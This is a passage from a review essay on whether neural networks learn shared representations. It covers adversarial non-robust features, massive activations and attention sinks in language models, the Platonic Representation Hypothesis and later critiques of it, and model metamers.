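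Recordings from two macaques make it unlikely that the shared dimensions are just a by-product of human labels, because monkeys have no words for objects and never trained on ImageNet. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system (a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.06 for untrained networks). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions also predicted this activity better than the less universal half. But the monkeys were looking at the same photographs of objects, so the recordings don't cover the images that THINGS leaves out.

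## Similarities between models found without naming a feature

Mahner and colleagues used a factorisation that favours groups of pictures with something in common. Models may also share patterns that no group of pictures would reveal, because people cannot see them or have no reason to look for them. Researchers have come across such patterns in attacks on image classifiers, in odd values inside language models and in comparisons of whole layers.

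### Patterns that people cannot see

A change to a photograph that is too slight for people to notice can make a network classify it differently. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. An adversarial example made for one network often misleads others too, even networks with a different architecture that were trained on different photographs.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these changes exploit real regularities in photographs. Like *Zoom In*, they define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input x. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

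E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero

It is robust if it still points to the right class, on average, after the most damaging small change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails the second condition. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.3 on ordinary photographs, and a change too small to see can lower it by 0.5, to −0.2. The feature then helps to classify the ordinary photographs but points to the wrong class in the altered ones.

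Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether a network could learn from non-robust features alone:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on photographs.
2. They took a photograph, say of a dog, chose a target class, say "cat", and changed the pixels slightly until the classifier chose "cat".
3. They labelled the new image "cat", although people would still see a dog.
4. They did this for the whole training set and trained a new network on the result.
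5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They chose the target class at random in one version and based it on the original class in the other, so that every dog might become a "cat" and every cat a "ship". The table gives the accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
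| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class set by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The last row is the most convincing because a network that had learned from what people can see would call every real dog a cat and do worse than guessing. The accuracy of the network in that row must therefore come from patterns that people can't see. Gabriel Goh found that traces of visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version.

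To study transfer between networks, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set of the second type with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often misled the architectures that learned most from these images. We should expect this if some architectures pick up more of the same invisible features as ResNet-50 than others do. Preetum Nakkiran instead constructed changes to images that did not transfer between networks. Networks trained on those images did not become good classifiers, so some adversarial examples rely on quirks of a single network.

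The experiment shows that networks can share features nobody would have looked for, but not how many. The 43.7 percent accuracy could come from a handful of invisible features or from thousands. Non-robust features are also defined by how easily a small change disrupts them, not by whether people can name them, so a very fine texture might be both non-robust and describable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, and points out that the original datasets relied on features from supervised models. Networks trained without labels might not share those features.

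### Very large activations and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, noticed a different recurring pattern when they plotted the activations that LLaMA2-7B passes from layer to layer. Of about 40,000 values in one layer's output for a short text, up to four were far larger than the rest. The largest was about 2,000, while the median was about 0.2. They called these values massive activations and found them in many other models, including GPT-2, Mixtral, Falcon and Phi-2.

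In each model, massive activations occupy a few fixed dimensions and appear suddenly in an early layer. They always occur at the first token. In some models they also occur at the first full stop or line break, or at words such as "and" and "of". Their values hardly depend on the text.

Sun and colleagues tested what the massive activations do by changing them in LLaMA2-7B. Setting four of them to zero reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, while setting four ordinary activations to zero had no effect. Fixing the massive activations at their average values left accuracy at 68.94 percent. The model therefore depends on the massive activations but not on their small variations, so they act as biases, which are constants that a network adds regardless of the input.

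In the layers after massive activations appear, attention heads give most of their weight to the tokens with those activations. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023), a study of running language models on continuous text, had already described the same concentration on the first tokens. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters needed several tokens as "attention sinks" to keep its predictions stable. A second model, trained with a special token at the start of every text, needed only that token.

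The usual explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move still has to put its weight somewhere. Putting nearly all of it on the first token lets the head add little to the output. To set the weights, the head scores each token, takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. If ten ordinary tokens score −5 and the first token scores 1, the first token gets e¹ / (e¹ + 10e⁻⁵), or about 98 percent of the weight. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this account, reporting sinks even in small models but none in models of up to a billion parameters whose attention weights did not have to add up to 1. Sun and colleagues likewise found that models trained with explicit bias terms in their attention layers did not develop massive activations.

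No one would have guessed from the study of language that models need the few huge constants called massive activations. But these carry almost no information about the text, so they are barely features in the sense used here. They recur because the models share a design constraint, and they disappear when researchers remove it. They are also hard to miss, and like entropy neurons, they attracted attention through unusual numbers rather than a recognisable meaning. An equally widespread pattern of ordinary size could easily go unnoticed.

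### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can avoid choosing features by comparing how two models arrange the same inputs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks with different training objectives, data and types of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

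Their main measure compares nearest neighbours:

s = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k

Nᴬ(i) is the set of k inputs closest to input i in model A, and Nᴮ(i) is the same for model B. If three of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, that input contributes 0.3 to the similarity score. The two models can take different types of input. For example, a vision model can process a set of pictures while a language model processes their captions.

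Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Language models that were better at predicting text were also more similar to vision models. To explain this, Huh and colleagues suggested that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and that training favours simple solutions. They also mentioned that researchers may push models towards human-like representations by designing them to imitate people.

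The highest similarity between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give 0.1 shared neighbours for the 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

### Correcting for width and depth

Larger models can look more similar for reasons that have nothing to do with what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. One is width, the number of dimensions in a layer. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, calculates how similar each pair of inputs is within each model, then compares these similarities between the two models. Its expected score for unrelated layers is above zero and grows roughly as d/n, where d is the width and n the number of inputs. Neighbour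 overlap has a chance level of k/(n − 1), where k is the number of nearest neighbours compared, so it does not depend on width.

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best similarity score. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models allow 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues rescaled the scores against a shuffled baseline, much as Mahner and colleagues did for their dimensions. They shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers after each shuffle, so the baseline also accounted for high scores the search could find by chance.

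They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The representations of more capable language models matched those of the vision models more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods. They presented it as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods.

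### How local is a neighbourhood?

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are about 1 percent of the set, so they are not very local. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept k at ten but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million pictures and captions. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but it remained stable when they let k grow to 1 percent of the set. In the small set, a picture of a car and its caption may have the same neighbour only because there are few other cars. Among millions of alternatives, the picture's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the caption's may be another caption about the same make.

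Pairs of vision models or of language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets. This may be the best evidence that models share fine structure that would be hard to name, since two vision models have to pick the same few photographs out of millions to overlap. The overlap probably overstates the similarity somewhat, because some near-duplicates remained after the team tried to remove them, and some pairs belonged to the same model family.

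Vision and language models seem to share mostly structure that we have words for. On ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues correlated the distances between pictures in a vision model with those in a language model. The correlation peaked at 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The added directions contained more than noise, because each model's agreement with its own full representation kept rising. The models' layouts of the categories matched much better than their complete orderings of the pictures.

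Researchers still dispute whether convergence is only local. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the shortest possible total link length. The share of links common to two models grew with model size, even after Gröger's correction. When the researchers also required the shared links to match closely in length, the trend flattened. They concluded that models share relations at both local and global scales, but much less of the exact geometry.

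Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 percent of the links the models shared, so the "global" measure mostly repeated the local one. They also argued that Gröger's correction can itself remove a global trend, because the chance level of the best score over all layers depends on properties of each model. In the LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned an upward trend in CKA (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of taking the best pair, the trend kept its direction. Global convergence therefore remains an open question.

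### Metamers and inverted images

A high similarity score doesn't establish that two models use the same properties of an image. One way to check is to construct a model metamer for one model and show it to other models or to people. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural input, though it may look quite different. Jenelle Feather and colleagues used this method in their 2023 paper *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* and found that people and networks differ in which inputs they treat as the same.

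According to *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025), Feather's team found that models could recognise metamers made from the early layers of other models with the same architecture. Recognition improved with adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples among the training images so that the network learns to depend less on non-robust features.

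Klabunde and colleagues did a similar experiment on the penultimate layer, to test a 2022 proposal by Haydn Jones and colleagues that adversarially trained networks all learn much the same representations. They started from a seed image of one class and changed it to minimise

‖f(s) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where f(s) and f(x) are the layer's activations for the altered seed and for a target image of another class. With ordinary networks, the result still looked almost exactly like the seed. With adversarially trained networks, parts of the target became visible. For a fish, these were the fins and the texture of the skin, but not the dark background.

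They then showed images made with one network to another. The more robust the networks were, the more often their predictions agreed. So the altered features carried over between networks better when people could see them. This is close to a direct comparison of describable and indescribable features, although it compares differently trained networks, not two sets of features within one network.

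The result is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues because a network trained on thousands of altered images can learn whatever invisible patterns they share and ignore the rest. An inverted image has to work by itself, and the procedure may have used a pattern that only one network responds to.

Tests on ordinary photographs gave less support to the proposal that robust networks are universal. As robustness increased, the networks' predictions agreed less often, though robust networks are also less accurate, which gives their predictions more ways to differ. Their representations became more similar on ImageNet by all four measures that Klabunde and colleagues used, but on CIFAR-10 and a smaller version of ImageNet, only a measure of shared neighbours rose significantly. On ImageNet, three of the measures gave higher similarity for photographs that the most robust networks classified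 differently than for those they classified alike.

Klabunde and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the final layer. When they replaced it with a newly trained one, the robust networks agreed more often but became less accurate. The team concluded that networks have universal and non-universal parts.

### Comparing named and unnamed structure

Models clearly share some structure that nobody named in advance, and some that people can't see, but on balance they seem to share it less consistently than named structure. Invisible changes carried over between networks less well than visible ones, and people could not interpret most of the dimensions that were least widely shared among the 162 vision models. Vision and language models mostly share a coarse arrangement by category. The main evidence on the other side is the agreement between vision models on which photographs, out of millions,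 are neighbours. That agreement probably depends on many details that have no names.

We can't calculate u_O, the rate at which unnamed features recur, from these findings. The 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10 is a share of photographs classified correctly, and 0.16 is a share of neighbours. Massive activations occur in nearly every language model examined, but they are a few values among tens of thousands. Adding more pictures can also lower a neighbour score from 0.135 to 0.008 without any change in the models.

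Even measures applied to the same models can disagree, because some are stricter than others. Suppose one model places three pictures at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth, and another places them at 1, 4 and 9. The order of the neighbours is identical, so neighbour overlap is perfect, but a measure that uses the distances will give a lower score. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the dispute over the Platonic hypothesis to such differences. Whole-layer comparisons also lack the list of features and the matching rule that a common rate would require.
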